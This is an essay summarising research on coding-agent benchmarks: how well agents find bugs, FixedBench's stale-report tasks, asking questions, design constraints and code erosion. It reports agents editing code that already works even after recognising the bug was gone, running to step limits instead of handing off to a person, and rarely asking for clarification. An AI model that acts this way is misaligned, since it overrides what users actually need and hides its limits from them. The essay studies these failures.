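All these results come from the system that runs a separate session for each small group of files. When Paina and colleagues had Luna review each project in one go, it reported only 65 bugs across all 20 projects, but 32.3% of them matched. Sonnet 5 reported 86, of which 17.4% matched. The few bugs that an agent reports this way are therefore much more likely to be ones that maintainers fix. This hints that agents can prioritize to some extent, though Luna's figure comes from only 21 matching findings.

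The sessions also changed how Claude Opus 5 compares with Sol. In SWE-sweep, Opus 5 attempted about a tenth as many repairs as Sol. On the five PROBE projects where the researchers ran Opus 5, it reported 1,707 bugs and Sol, at medium effort, reported 1,694, with almost equal recall (21.2% and 20.9%). Opus 5 may therefore have attempted few repairs in SWE-sweep because it stopped early, not because it was worse at recognizing bugs.

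### Most of the unmatched findings are real bugs

To test whether a precision of 7% meant that agents mostly report bugs that do not exist, Paina and colleagues had other models judge 100 findings from each of nine models. The judges had to write a working demonstration of each bug. They confirmed about 85% of the findings on which they reached a verdict. The rate ranged from 64% for Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and Sol.

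That figure may be somewhat high. One researcher graded 180 of the findings without seeing the model judges' verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. When the researcher and the judges both reached a verdict, they agreed 93% of the time, but the judges had confirmed 35 of the 43 findings the researcher was unsure about. Counting only the researcher's firm verdicts, 75% of the findings were valid.

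Precision also has a ceiling that does not depend on the agent, because maintainers continue to fix old bugs after the 18 months end. Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the pace of past fixes. The curves predict that maintainers will fix between 5,195 and 5,884 of the bugs present in January 2025 within five years, and between 7,197 and 9,389 within ten. Suppose a perfect finder reported exactly those bugs and nothing else. Only the 2,457 reference bugs would count as matches, so its precision would be:

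- 2,457 ÷ 5,195 ≈ 47% on the lowest five-year estimate
- 2,457 ÷ 9,389 ≈ 26% on the highest ten-year estimate

The range depends on how far ahead the estimate goes. With no time limit, the same three curves give totals from about 13,000 to about 748,000 bugs, so the data are of very little use for predicting the distant future. But even the 26% is more than three times the best precision any agent reached.

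By the same method, if about 7% of the agents' findings match fixes from the first 18 months, roughly 21% to 27% would match fixes from the first ten years. With 85% of the findings valid, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents report would remain unfixed after a decade if maintainers kept the same pace.

### Different kinds of bugs

Paina and colleagues sorted all the bugs into 33 types. Agents resemble one another in the types they report and differ from the maintainers:

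| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Failure on a legal extreme value, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Faulty text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| No code for one of the supported kinds of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |

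An agent can often recognise the first three by reading a few lines of code. A reader who doesn't know what the program should support won't notice that something is missing, but a user who tries the unsupported input finds out at once.

The bugs that maintainers fixed and the ones that agents found also differ in what it takes to trigger them. Of the bugs that maintainers fixed, 10.8% appear only in a particular environment, such as one operating system or one version of another library, compared with 4.7% of agents' findings. Another 3.8% become visible only when a person looks at the output or uses the interface, compared with 0.7% of agents' findings.

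The gap persists within each type. Two runs of Luna overlap with each other by a median of 6.3 times as much as either overlaps with the maintainers' list. Different models also tend to find the same bugs. In one comparison, another model found a reference bug 87% of the time when all nine Luna runs had found it, and 5% of the time when none had. Running several models on the same project would therefore recover fewer of the missed bugs than one might hope.

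### Whether past fixes reveal importance

PROBE treats a fix as a sign that a bug mattered to the maintainers. Paina and colleagues acknowledge that an unfixed bug may still be important, because the maintainers may not know about it or may not have time to fix it. But they argue that if maintainers had only run out of time, the bugs they left would be of the same types as the ones they fixed. The bugs that agents find are of different types from the fixed ones, so the researchers conclude that the fixes reflect priorities.

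This does not address the other possibility, that the maintainers never knew about the bugs. Maintainers can only rank the bugs they hear about. Users complain when a file will not load, but they may not notice a slightly wrong number. Even if maintainers fixed every reported bug in the order they heard about it, their fixes would still differ in type from a list that an agent made by reading code. Paina and colleagues similarly suggest that people tend to find failures that show up when the program runs, while agents tend to find logic errors with subtle effects.

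The fact that someone noticed a bug is still some evidence that it matters. A bug that nobody has run into in years of use has probably done users little harm. The exceptions are security holes and wrong results that look right, which can do harm without anyone complaining. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons are the largest group of defects that agents find, so these exceptions could matter.

The order of the fixes offers another check. If maintainers fix the most important bugs first, an agent that judges importance well should find more of the bugs fixed early than of those fixed late. Agents showed no clear preference for either, but this order, too, depends partly on when someone happened to report each bug.

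Submitting the unmatched findings to the maintainers, each with a working fix, would test importance more directly. In their appendix, Paina and colleagues define a bug as a defect that a maintainer would fix if shown it along with an available fix. That is less demanding than finding the bug and writing the fix unaided, and PROBE's precision does not measure how many findings would meet this definition.

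Sol's 8,285 findings average about 414 per project, so an agent that repaired them all would give maintainers hundreds of patches to review. An agent that works unattended therefore needs to rank its findings, even if nearly all of them are real.

### Reports of bugs that someone has already fixed

Issue trackers contain many reports that no longer need work. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports. When a developer fixes a bug, duplicate reports of it may stay open, and an agent that picks up reports automatically will eventually receive one.

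FixedBench recreates this situation with 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent receives the usual issue text, but the code already contains the gold patch. The right response is abstention, which here means leaving the program's code unchanged. The agent may add tests or edit comments and documentation without penalty.

In the main setting, an agent can easily discover that the bug is gone, because it can run the code and the most recent commit in the project's history is the fix. Even so, agents using five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

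In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) independently ran a smaller version of this test with four models and a simple scaffold. Every model edited code that was already correct in 60% to 90% of its runs. Each model's 50 runs covered only ten tasks, so the exact rates are less reliable than those from FixedBench.

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four sets of instructions. "Issue" is the report alone. "Edit" adds a request to edit the code to address the report. "Reproduce" tells the agent to reproduce the problem first, then fix it and check the result. "Abstain or fix" also starts with reproduction, but adds that if the problem is no longer present, the agent should "report that and don't make changes". The researchers also measured how each set of instructions affects the resolve rate on normal Verified tasks, where the bug is still there:

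| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6: abstains on fixed code | GPT-5.4 mini: abstains on fixed code | Sonnet 4.6: resolve rate | GPT-5.4 mini: resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

Each figure has a margin of about four to seven points either way. Telling the agents to reproduce the problem did not help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Telling them that making no change was acceptable raised abstention over the plain issue by 15.5 points for one model and 28 for the other. With the plain issue, GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate stayed between 60% and 66% at every level of reasoning effort.

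Records of Sonnet's runs help explain this. According to a model judge, whose labels contain a fair number of errors, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of the runs with "Reproduce" and 81.0% of those with "Abstain or fix". But it abstained in only 65.5% of the "Reproduce" runs, compared with 80.5% of the "Abstain or fix" runs. By the judge's labels, at least 14% of the "Reproduce" runs therefore ended in an edit even though Sonnet had recognised that the bug was gone.

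When agents were given the plain issue, 87.1% of the runs that ended in an edit included a repair for a similar problem instead of the reported one. Some of those edits may have been improvements. FixedBench counts them all as failures, on the premise that a stale report doesn't justify changing working code.

The agents did worse when the evidence was harder to get. Without the project's history or a working set-up, Sonnet's abstention on the plain issue fell from 65.0% to 50.0%. In the same condition, "abstain or fix" raised it to 72.9%. Making the evidence easier to get, by adding the developer's test for the bug to the repository, raised abstention to 72.7%. More than a quarter of those runs still ended in an edit, even though the test passed.

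An explicit way to stop also helped when agents could not finish a task without outside help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents such tasks, for example ones where the source files were read-only. In 98.6% of the runs the agent gathered enough evidence to know it could not finish alone, yet 34.0% of the runs continued until they reached the step limit. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced that share to 6.7%.

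### Code that is only partly fixed

An agent that abstains more often will also abstain when it should not. To measure this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the tasks and kept 150 in which its patch failed. They applied each failed patch to the code and gave the issue to the stronger agents, which had to notice that the patch was wrong or incomplete.

With the plain issue, Sonnet left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. "Abstain or fix" raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. Sonnet was less likely to resolve a task when it started from a failed patch. It resolved 8.7% of tasks that way, compared with 27.3% of the same tasks when it started from the original code.

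With either set of instructions, both models left the partly fixed code alone at least as often as the correct code, so a user could infer almost nothing from their abstention about whether an existing repair was right. Telling the agents that they could abstain made them more willing to stop, but there was no sign that it made them better at telling good repairs from bad ones. The same instructions barely changed the resolve rate on normal tasks, so the agents could still recognise an untouched bug.

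These 150 tasks are unusually hard: Sonnet scored only 27.3% on them with the original code. Hard tasks in Verified often have faulty tests, so GPT-5 nano's patch may have fixed the reported problem in some of them and failed only because of the tests. Abstaining would be correct in those cases. They probably explain part of the high abstention rate, though nobody has measured how much.

### A habit that costs nothing on ordinary benchmarks

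An empty patch scores zero on every SWE-bench task, so the benchmark does not penalize an agent that always edits the code it receives. GPT-5.4 mini had its highest resolve rate, 69.0%, with the "Edit" instructions, but it was also least likely to leave fixed code unchanged with them. The differences in resolve rate are within the margin of error, but a developer who chose instructions by benchmark score alone would have picked the worst ones for stale reports.

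The cost appears when some of the reports are stale. Let q be their share. Then:

share of reports handled correctly = (1 − q) × resolve rate + q × abstention rate on fixed code

On an ordinary benchmark q is 0, so the second term disappears. If 20% of the reports are stale, GPT-5.4 mini handles 62.5% of all reports correctly with "Edit" and 70.1% with "Abstain or fix". "Edit" does better only when fewer than about 6% are stale. The calculation counts a needless edit and an unrepaired bug as equally bad, and it leaves out partly fixed code, where "Abstain or fix" does worse.

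Mehta compares an agent's resolve rate to a medical test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects. The resolve rate does not measure the equivalent of specificity, the share of healthy patients the test correctly clears. Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a test, because a test that calls everyone sick has perfect sensitivity.

When a change is needed, agents do not seem to write much more unnecessary code than developers do. Goel and colleagues took 6,728 successful patches for Verified, removed one block of changed code at a time and reran the tests. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in agents' patches were necessary for the tests to pass, compared with 86.4% in developers' patches. Under a stricter check that also compared behaviour outside the tests, the share was slightly higher for developers. The needless edits in FixedBench therefore seem to come more from a failure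 to question whether the task needs any code than from a general tendency to write too much.

### Possible reasons for the habit

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the habit to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Most coding tasks at this stage need a change, so a model would rarely earn a reward by leaving the code alone. This explanation fits the finding that the agents did much better when told that abstention counted as success.

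This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers tested finished models and did not compare models trained with and without tasks that need no change. They also liken the behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, since an agent that edits already fixed code has accepted a report that something is broken. A model could have learned this tendency from conversation as easily as from coding tasks.

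*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) suggests another possible source. People tend to improve things by adding to them and overlook what they could take away, and language models show the same bias in controlled tests. This bias explains a reluctance to delete code better than a reluctance to do nothing, but the two may be related. FixedBench has no human results, so it is unclear how often a developer given the same stale report would edit the code.

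Some evidence suggests that rewards can change this kind of judgement. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when a task lacks information or contradicts itself. In the same paper, training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for well-judged questions made it better at asking and helped it complete more tasks, including in areas outside its training. This makes it more plausible that the habit comes from training, but doesn't prove it, because training might also correct a habit that has another cause.

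### Asking instead of guessing

When an issue report leaves out something important, the agent's best response may be to ask about it rather than edit the code or abstain. The standard benchmark format gives the agent nobody to ask. HiL-Bench points out that this format also rewards a lucky guess as much as a question that would have settled the matter.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the issues in SWE-bench Verified and remove details such as error messages. GPT-4o also played the user and could answer the agents' questions from the full issue. Every agent resolved more tasks when its instructions required it to ask questions than when it had only the shortened issue. With required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate with full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

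Without being told they could ask questions, the agents almost never did. The researchers then mixed shortened and complete issues and told the agents that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues, which fell to 18% when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B also asked about more than 90% of the complete issues. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

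*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models and measures how much help agents need, not whether they ask for it. Its 109 tasks are rebuilt from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. A model plays the developer and steps in when the agent goes wrong or when the original developer would have added a requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 63% of the tasks and needed the equivalent of 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax 2.7 completed 40% and needed 2.17.

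Of the seven models tested, those that completed more tasks needed fewer corrections. This is partly unavoidable, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the simulated developer more to correct. The benchmark also works best when the user's goal is clear, and its creators acknowledge that it includes few ambiguous tasks, where a question from the agent would help most.

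## Design choices that the tests do not see

An agent that makes a needed change that works has also decided where to put the code, which existing functions to reuse and how to handle failures. Programmers call these decisions design. Two patches can differ greatly in design and still pass the same tests.

### Same test results, same score

The patch X affects resolved(X) only through the results of the listed tests on R∘X. If another patch Y produces the same results, then resolved(X) = resolved(Y), however different the code is. The score therefore cannot reflect differences in quality between such patches, as with the clean and clumsy fixes for Django's login bug.

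Many other design choices fit the same argument. Suppose a user reports that an online shop still accepts discount codes for a few hours after they expire. The hidden test places an order with an expired code and checks that the customer pays the full price. In each row of this invented example, both patches could pass:

| Design choice | One patch | Another patch |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Changes the module that holds the discount rules | Adds a check to the checkout page |
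| Duplication | Calls the shop's existing function for comparing dates | Contains a second copy of that function |
| Dependencies | Receives the current time from the code that calls it | Makes the discount module import the web-page module to get the time |
| Error handling | Reports the expired code through the shop's standard error | Silently ignores the code |
| Public interface | Leaves the functions that other programs call as they are | Adds an option to one of those functions |
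| Cause or symptom | Corrects the time zone in which the shop saves expiry dates | Subtracts a few hours at checkout |

Some of these differences affect what the shop does. Subtracting hours at checkout leaves the wrong dates in the database, so a page that lists a customer's valid codes would still show expired ones, and a test of that page would expose the fault. A second copy of the date function does not change how the shop treats orders, so no test of the shop's behaviour can detect it.

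Agents that resolve more tasks might also write better-designed code. If so, an agent's resolve rate would be indirect evidence of design quality, even though the verdict on any single task is not. Only measurement can show whether they do.

### Ten years of duplicate options in Django

A Django form can offer a drop-down list of database records, and a developer can restrict the list with a condition. Wesseling reported in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* that some conditions made the same record appear more than once. For example, if a form offers only authors who have published an article, an author with three articles could appear three times, because the database query returns one row per matching article.

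Django's developers merged a fix that added `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop identical rows, but reverted it shortly before the release of Django 1.3. The database has to compare rows to find duplicates, and urandom pointed out in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that PostgreSQL cannot compare values in a column of type `point`. Sites with such a column got an error where they had previously got a list. Another developer found that the fix also failed on Oracle when records had long text fields.

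The developers then considered several other designs. One left the query alone and removed the duplicates in Python just before showing the form. This fixes what the form displays, but a commenter had noted that choosing a duplicated option also caused an error, because Django expected one record and the query returned several. Wesseling's patch for this approach therefore had to filter the records in two places, and one of Django's lead developers was unhappy with it. Wesseling also tried grouping the rows by their unique identifier.

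About ten years after the revert, a new pull request closed the report. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* that its reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. In the example, `Exists()` checks whether each author has at least one matching article, so each author appears at most once and the database never has to compare whole rows.

The task is now part of SWE-bench. Yu and colleagues gave it to Live-SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent added `distinct()`, the same fix that Django's developers had merged and then withdrawn, and passed every test.

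A test could in principle catch this patch, which causes errors on some databases. But when a developer asked for a test in 2011, Wesseling said the problem was "pretty hard to test". The test would need a PostgreSQL server and a table with an unusual column. The choice of design also involves more than correctness. In a discussion of a related problem, Django's *Admin searches should use distinct, if query involves joins* (2012), a developer warned that nested queries, the kind `Exists()` produces, would benefit some databases and cause trouble on others. Choosing between the designs requires knowing something about which databases people use with Django and what they store in them.

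### How far more checks would go

More tests would expose design choices that change what a program does, such as using `distinct()`. For the others, developers have linters, which are tools that examine code without running it. *What to Fix?* (2017) traces linters back to a 1979 program for C that flagged wasteful or error-prone constructions. Linters have traditionally checked such details, but they increasingly check design as well.

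Automatic checks could cover several of the choices in the discount example. A dependency rule can forbid the discount module from importing the web-page module, and a clone detector can find the second copy of the date function. Ordinary tests can enforce performance limits, as the test for Django's login bug already does by counting database queries.

Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, estimated how much of code review static analysis tools could cover. They collected 1,323 defects that reviewers pointed out in 493 pull requests, restated each as a violation of a rule, and asked what kind of tool could check the rule. They concluded that tools could in principle detect up to 76% of the defects. An earlier study they cite found that PMD, a widely used tool, could detect 16%.

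The 76% is a deliberately optimistic upper limit, and much of it has little to do with design. Style checkers account for about a third of the 76%, and almost half of the defects they could detect concern formatting, such as spacing and empty lines. Violations of a project's architecture make up 4.5% of all defects, and duplicated code makes up 2.1%.

The remaining 24% depend on information a tool cannot get from the structure of the code alone. One reviewer objected that a program logged an event at the wrong level of importance, which depends on what the event means to users. Another decided that a failure was serious enough to need its own error in the public interface. Reviewers also objected to names that misdescribed a variable's purpose, and to code that mixed several purposes in one place. Mehrpour and LaToza suggest that future tools could learn to make some of these judgements from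 names, comments and documentation, but others depend on knowledge only the developers have.

Other judgements depend on how the code will change. Two similar functions are a problem if developers will have to change them together, but harmless if each will change separately. Developers cannot determine which will happen from the current code alone.

A benchmark designer would also have to write each rule before seeing the patch, which means anticipating every poor design that an agent might choose. Many of the checkable defects broke project-specific conventions, which reviewers often notice only when a contributor breaks them.

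In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by inventing both the tasks and the rules. Each of their 21 small C++ tasks has hidden tests of behaviour and a hidden check of one design quality, such as reuse of existing code. They tried 23 combinations of model and set-up. Of the 483 results, 239 passed the behaviour tests, and 64 of these (27%) failed the design check.

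Three tasks produced 48 of the 64 failures, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In one, the agent has to make the function `add` work for four types of number. Seventeen of the 23 configurations wrote a separate, almost identical definition for each type. The check requires one general definition, so that a fifth type would not need another copy. A reviewer might not insist on this for a one-line function.

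Checks on structure can also reject code that has the right structure. One task asks for a new type that gives a sorting step access to only the data it needs, and the check looks for names such as `SortView` or `IHitSorting`. An agent that builds the same structure under another name could fail, as in pylint-4551. Zhu and colleagues reply that the names follow a pattern already present in the repository. Another check treats a call to `std::stoi`, a standard function for turning text into a number, as a sign that the agent has duplicated the existing parsing code. This check might miss duplication that uses different functions.

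### SWE-Shield: constraints from code reviews

SWE-Shield, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, adds 1,787 design constraints to 495 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A design constraint is a project's requirement on how a change is made. The team took these from real projects by looking through the discussions where developers review pull requests.

A language model read the review comments six at a time and extracted suggestions about design. For each suggestion, the team compared the code before and after the comment to see whether the contributor had followed the suggestion. They then merged similar suggestions into constraints. Each constraint states a design problem, one or more solutions, and the conditions under which each applies.

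This produced 10,885 constraints. The team matched each task with constraints from the review of the pull request that resolved the issue, and with constraints from elsewhere in the project's history if their text resembled a description of the developer's fix. Two annotators checked all 2,458 matches, and the team kept 1,787, or between three and four per task.

One constraint concerns a Django function that locks a file so that two processes do not write to it at once. If another process already holds the lock, Python raises `BlockingIOError`, and the constraint requires the function to catch only that error. The agents tended to catch `OSError`, a much broader class of errors that also covers faults unrelated to locking. Code that calls the function could then mistake one of those faults for a locked file.

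To grade a patch, three language models label each constraint as satisfied, violated or neutral, which means that it does not apply to this patch. A label of satisfied or violated needs two votes. A patch counts as satisfying the design constraints only if at least one applies and it meets all that do. The results for the three agents on the Verified part and the best of the four on the Pro part were:

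| Agent and model | Part | Pass the tests | Satisfy the constraints | Violate at least one | No constraint applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | Verified | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

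Satisfaction rates across the whole study ranged from 32.6% to 50.2%, and the table includes both extremes. On the Pro part, all four models ran in the same scaffold. Their pass rates ranged from 13.4% to 42.7%, but their satisfaction rates differed by only about 11 points. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Do patches that pass have better designs?

Yu and colleagues also tested whether patches that pass are more likely to satisfy the constraints. The percentages for Live-SWE-agent correspond to 243 tasks:

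| | Satisfies the constraints | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 84 | 103 |
| Fails the tests | 20 | 36 |

Of the patches that passed, 45% satisfied the constraints, compared with 36% of those that failed. Cramér's V expresses the strength of such a relationship as a number from 0 to 1. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row:

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

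V is 0 when the share of patches that satisfy the constraints is the same in both rows, and 1 when every patch that passes satisfies them and every patch that fails does not. For these numbers V is 0.08. Yu and colleagues report 0.07, which includes a standard correction for small samples. The highest value for any agent was 0.12, so whether a patch passes is a very weak predictor of whether it satisfies the constraints.

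The data are too sparse to rule out a relationship between passing the tests and satisfying the constraints. Only 56 of Live-SWE-agent's patches failed, so the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. For six of the seven agents, patches that passed were at least slightly more likely to satisfy the constraints.

The team states that this comparison leaves out patches to which no constraint applied, but its published figures add up only if those patches count as not satisfying the constraints. Live-SWE-agent had 51 such patches. Even if all 51 were among the 103 patches in the top right of the table, at least 52 of the 103 violated a constraint. At most 88 did, because there were 88 violations in total. According to the verifier, then, between 28% and 47% of this agent's passing patches violated at least one constraint.

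### How far to trust the verifier

At least two of the three models agreed on a label in about 95% of cases, but at least two of three voters choosing at random among three labels would agree 78% of the time. More informative evidence comes from two experts who examined the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them.

Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for this comparison, which looks too high. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If the experts and the models used the three labels in similar proportions, they would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so 80.8% agreement would give a kappa of at most about 0.71.

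An error rate of about one in five affects both main results. One wrong "violated" label is enough to fail a patch, but a wrong "satisfied" label changes the result only if the patch has no other violation, so errors may lower the satisfaction rate. Random errors also weaken any measured relationship between passing and design, so the true values of V could be higher than reported.

It is also unclear whether projects treat the constraints as binding. Yu and colleagues found that maintainers had merged some gold patches that do not fully comply with them. A reviewer's suggestion may have been a preference, or a rule with exceptions. The constraints also vary in importance. The team set out to exclude simple style rules, yet its examples of project conventions include the use of f-strings, one of several ways to insert values into text in Python. Without knowing how often the gold patches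 satisfy the constraints, nobody can tell how much worse the agents did than the developers.

An agent may also have no way to discover a constraint. Some constraints come from the review of the developer's own fix, which happened after the snapshot the agent receives. Before the final fix, Django's tracker already recorded what had happened to `distinct()`, but the issue text did not. SWE-sweep excludes bugs that an agent could not recognise from the repository, but SWE-Shield does not filter its constraints this way.

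To test whether agents violate constraints because they don't know them, Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each task and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pass rate also fell for every model tested except GPT-5. In one revision, the agent recognised that it should reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions but still wrote its own version for some cases.

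Ignorance of a project's preferences explains only some of the recorded violations. The rest could come from agents' difficulty applying the constraints, errors by the verifier, or constraints that did not fit the task.

### Do agents write more code than they need?

The over-editing study by Goel and colleagues has a human baseline but addresses a narrower question. It covers 7,660 successful runs, including 932 on DeepSWE. A block of changed lines counts as unneeded if the hidden tests still pass without it.

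On Verified, the median model changes 1.09 times as many lines as the developer when test files are excluded, and 0.86 times as many when only program code is counted, without documentation or comments. Including test files raises the ratio to 2.33, but this overstates the difference because it compares an agent's code and tests with a gold patch that contains no tests.

The extra edits include all test edits as well as the unneeded blocks. On Verified, 61% of the extra edits are tests, 21% are program code and 13% are documentation. On DeepSWE, where most tasks require a whole feature, 58% are program code.

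The tests that agents write are often useful. Goel and colleagues inserted small artificial bugs into the patched code on 271 of the tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the hidden tests. They also caught more than a fifth of the bugs that the hidden tests missed. The agents' tests don't affect the score, because the grader runs only the listed tests.

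On DeepSWE, as on Verified, agents' program code is about as necessary as developers' by this measure. On average, 79.7% of the blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 78.5% in a developer's patch.

### Why a stronger check favours developers

The hidden tests do not cover everything a patch does, so Goel and colleagues added a second check for the blocks they had classified as unneeded based on the tests. A language model wrote short programs that call the changed code, and the researchers ran these on the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's version. They reclassified a block as needed if removing it changed the behaviour and the developer's version behaved like the full patch.

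On Verified, the second check raised the developers' average share of needed blocks from 86.4% to 97.0% and the agents' from 88.7% to 92.5%, so the agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The developers gained more because the check uses the developer's patch as its standard. Suppose a task concerns a function that reads dates, and the developer also makes it accept dates with spaces around them, which no test covers. Removing the block that does this makes the function differ from the developer's version, so the block counts as needed. If an agent instead makes the function accept dates written with dots, its block counts as unneeded because the developer's version does not accept them, even though the two additions might be equally sensible.

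The check reclassified 84% of the developers' blocks it examined but only 35% of the agents'. Goel and colleagues also tried a neutral rule that counts a block as needed if removing it changes the behaviour in any way. Under this rule, agents scored 97.8% and developers 97.0%. The comparison therefore depends on whether behaviour that the developer did not add counts as excess, a design judgement that the issue often leaves open.

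### The third of developers' code that the tests do not miss

Judged by the hidden tests alone, 434 of the 1,317 blocks of code (33%) in developers' patches for Verified are unneeded. This is higher than the 13.6% implied by the 86.4% average because the average weights every patch equally. Half of the patches have only one block, which counts as needed by definition, and most of the unneeded blocks are in patches with many blocks.

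An agent could leave out any one of these 434 blocks and still resolve the task. Goel and colleagues ran the second check on 432 of them and found that removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 363 cases. In those cases, the developer had added behaviour that the tests did not check. The researchers removed only one block at a time, so an agent might not be able to leave out all of them together. For example, the tests might pass when either of two blocks is missing but fail when both are.

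On SWE-bench Pro, the hidden tests cover even less of the developers' work. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.3 Codex solved, only about half of the blocks in an average developer patch were needed to pass the tests.

Models with similar resolve rates can also differ in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 80.6% of Verified and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 81.4%, but Sonnet left an average of 0.34 unneeded blocks per solved task and Gemini left 1.23. Across the 18 models on Verified, the necessity of the code had almost no correlation with the resolve rate (−0.10). On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

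The block test checks whether code is necessary, which is only one part of design, and it does not detect duplication. In the clumsy fix for Django's login bug, removing either copy of the login code would make some logins fail, so both would count as necessary.

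## Design choices that show only in later changes

The duplicated login code in the clumsy Django fix does no harm until a developer has to change how logins work. Two patches that get the same score today can therefore cause very different amounts of work a year later.

An issue-and-test task ends after the agent's first change, and the next task starts from a fresh snapshot of code that people wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own patch. People have also already chosen the architecture. For example, Django's developers decided that each way of logging in would have its own `authenticate()` function, and an agent that fixes the login bug only has to work within that design.

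To show whether an agent's code is easy to extend, a benchmark has to make the agent extend it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of its earlier conversation. The agent never sees the requirements for later checkpoints in advance.

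The specifications describe only the commands or web requests the program accepts and the output it returns. They name no internal functions or files, and the hidden tests run the finished program from outside. The agent can therefore organise the code as it likes, and a patch cannot fail a test for giving a helper function the wrong name, as it could in pylint-4551.

### A code search tool in five stages

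One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code:

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, a pattern that describes text |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Match patterns by the structure of the code |
| 4 | Select parts of that structure by rule, and apply automatic fixes |
| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files too |

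The simplest program for the first checkpoint opens every `.py` file and searches the text. Another program might keep a table of languages and put file reading, matching and printing in separate functions. Both can pass every test at this stage. At the second checkpoint, the simple program needs changes wherever it assumes Python, while the other mainly needs two new rows in its table.

The third checkpoint is harder to meet with a program built around text search. It lets users search for `$X == $X`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code, to find places where a program compares something with itself. A text search cannot do this reliably because the piece of code may contain nested brackets, so the tool has to parse each file into a tree using the grammar of its language. An agent that adds this alongside the old search then has two mechanisms to extend at the fifth checkpoint,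 which introduces three more languages. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues print, a single function has grown to 117 lines by then, with branches for each kind of rule and each kind of match inside one loop.

Whether the simple first version was a mistake is debatable. Programmers often warn against building for needs that nobody has yet, and a table of languages with one row would look excessive if the tool never grew. But an experienced developer might guess from the first specification that more languages will follow, because each search rule can include a list of languages and each result includes its language, even though Python is the only one allowed. Preparing for growth is also more likely to be useful in SlopCodeBench, where the requirements always grow, than in projects where many planned extensions never happen.

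### Measuring erosion and verbosity

To track structure, Orlanski and colleagues calculate two measures from the code after each checkpoint.

The first, erosion, shows how much of a program's logic is concentrated in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. A function's mass combines this number with its length:

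mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

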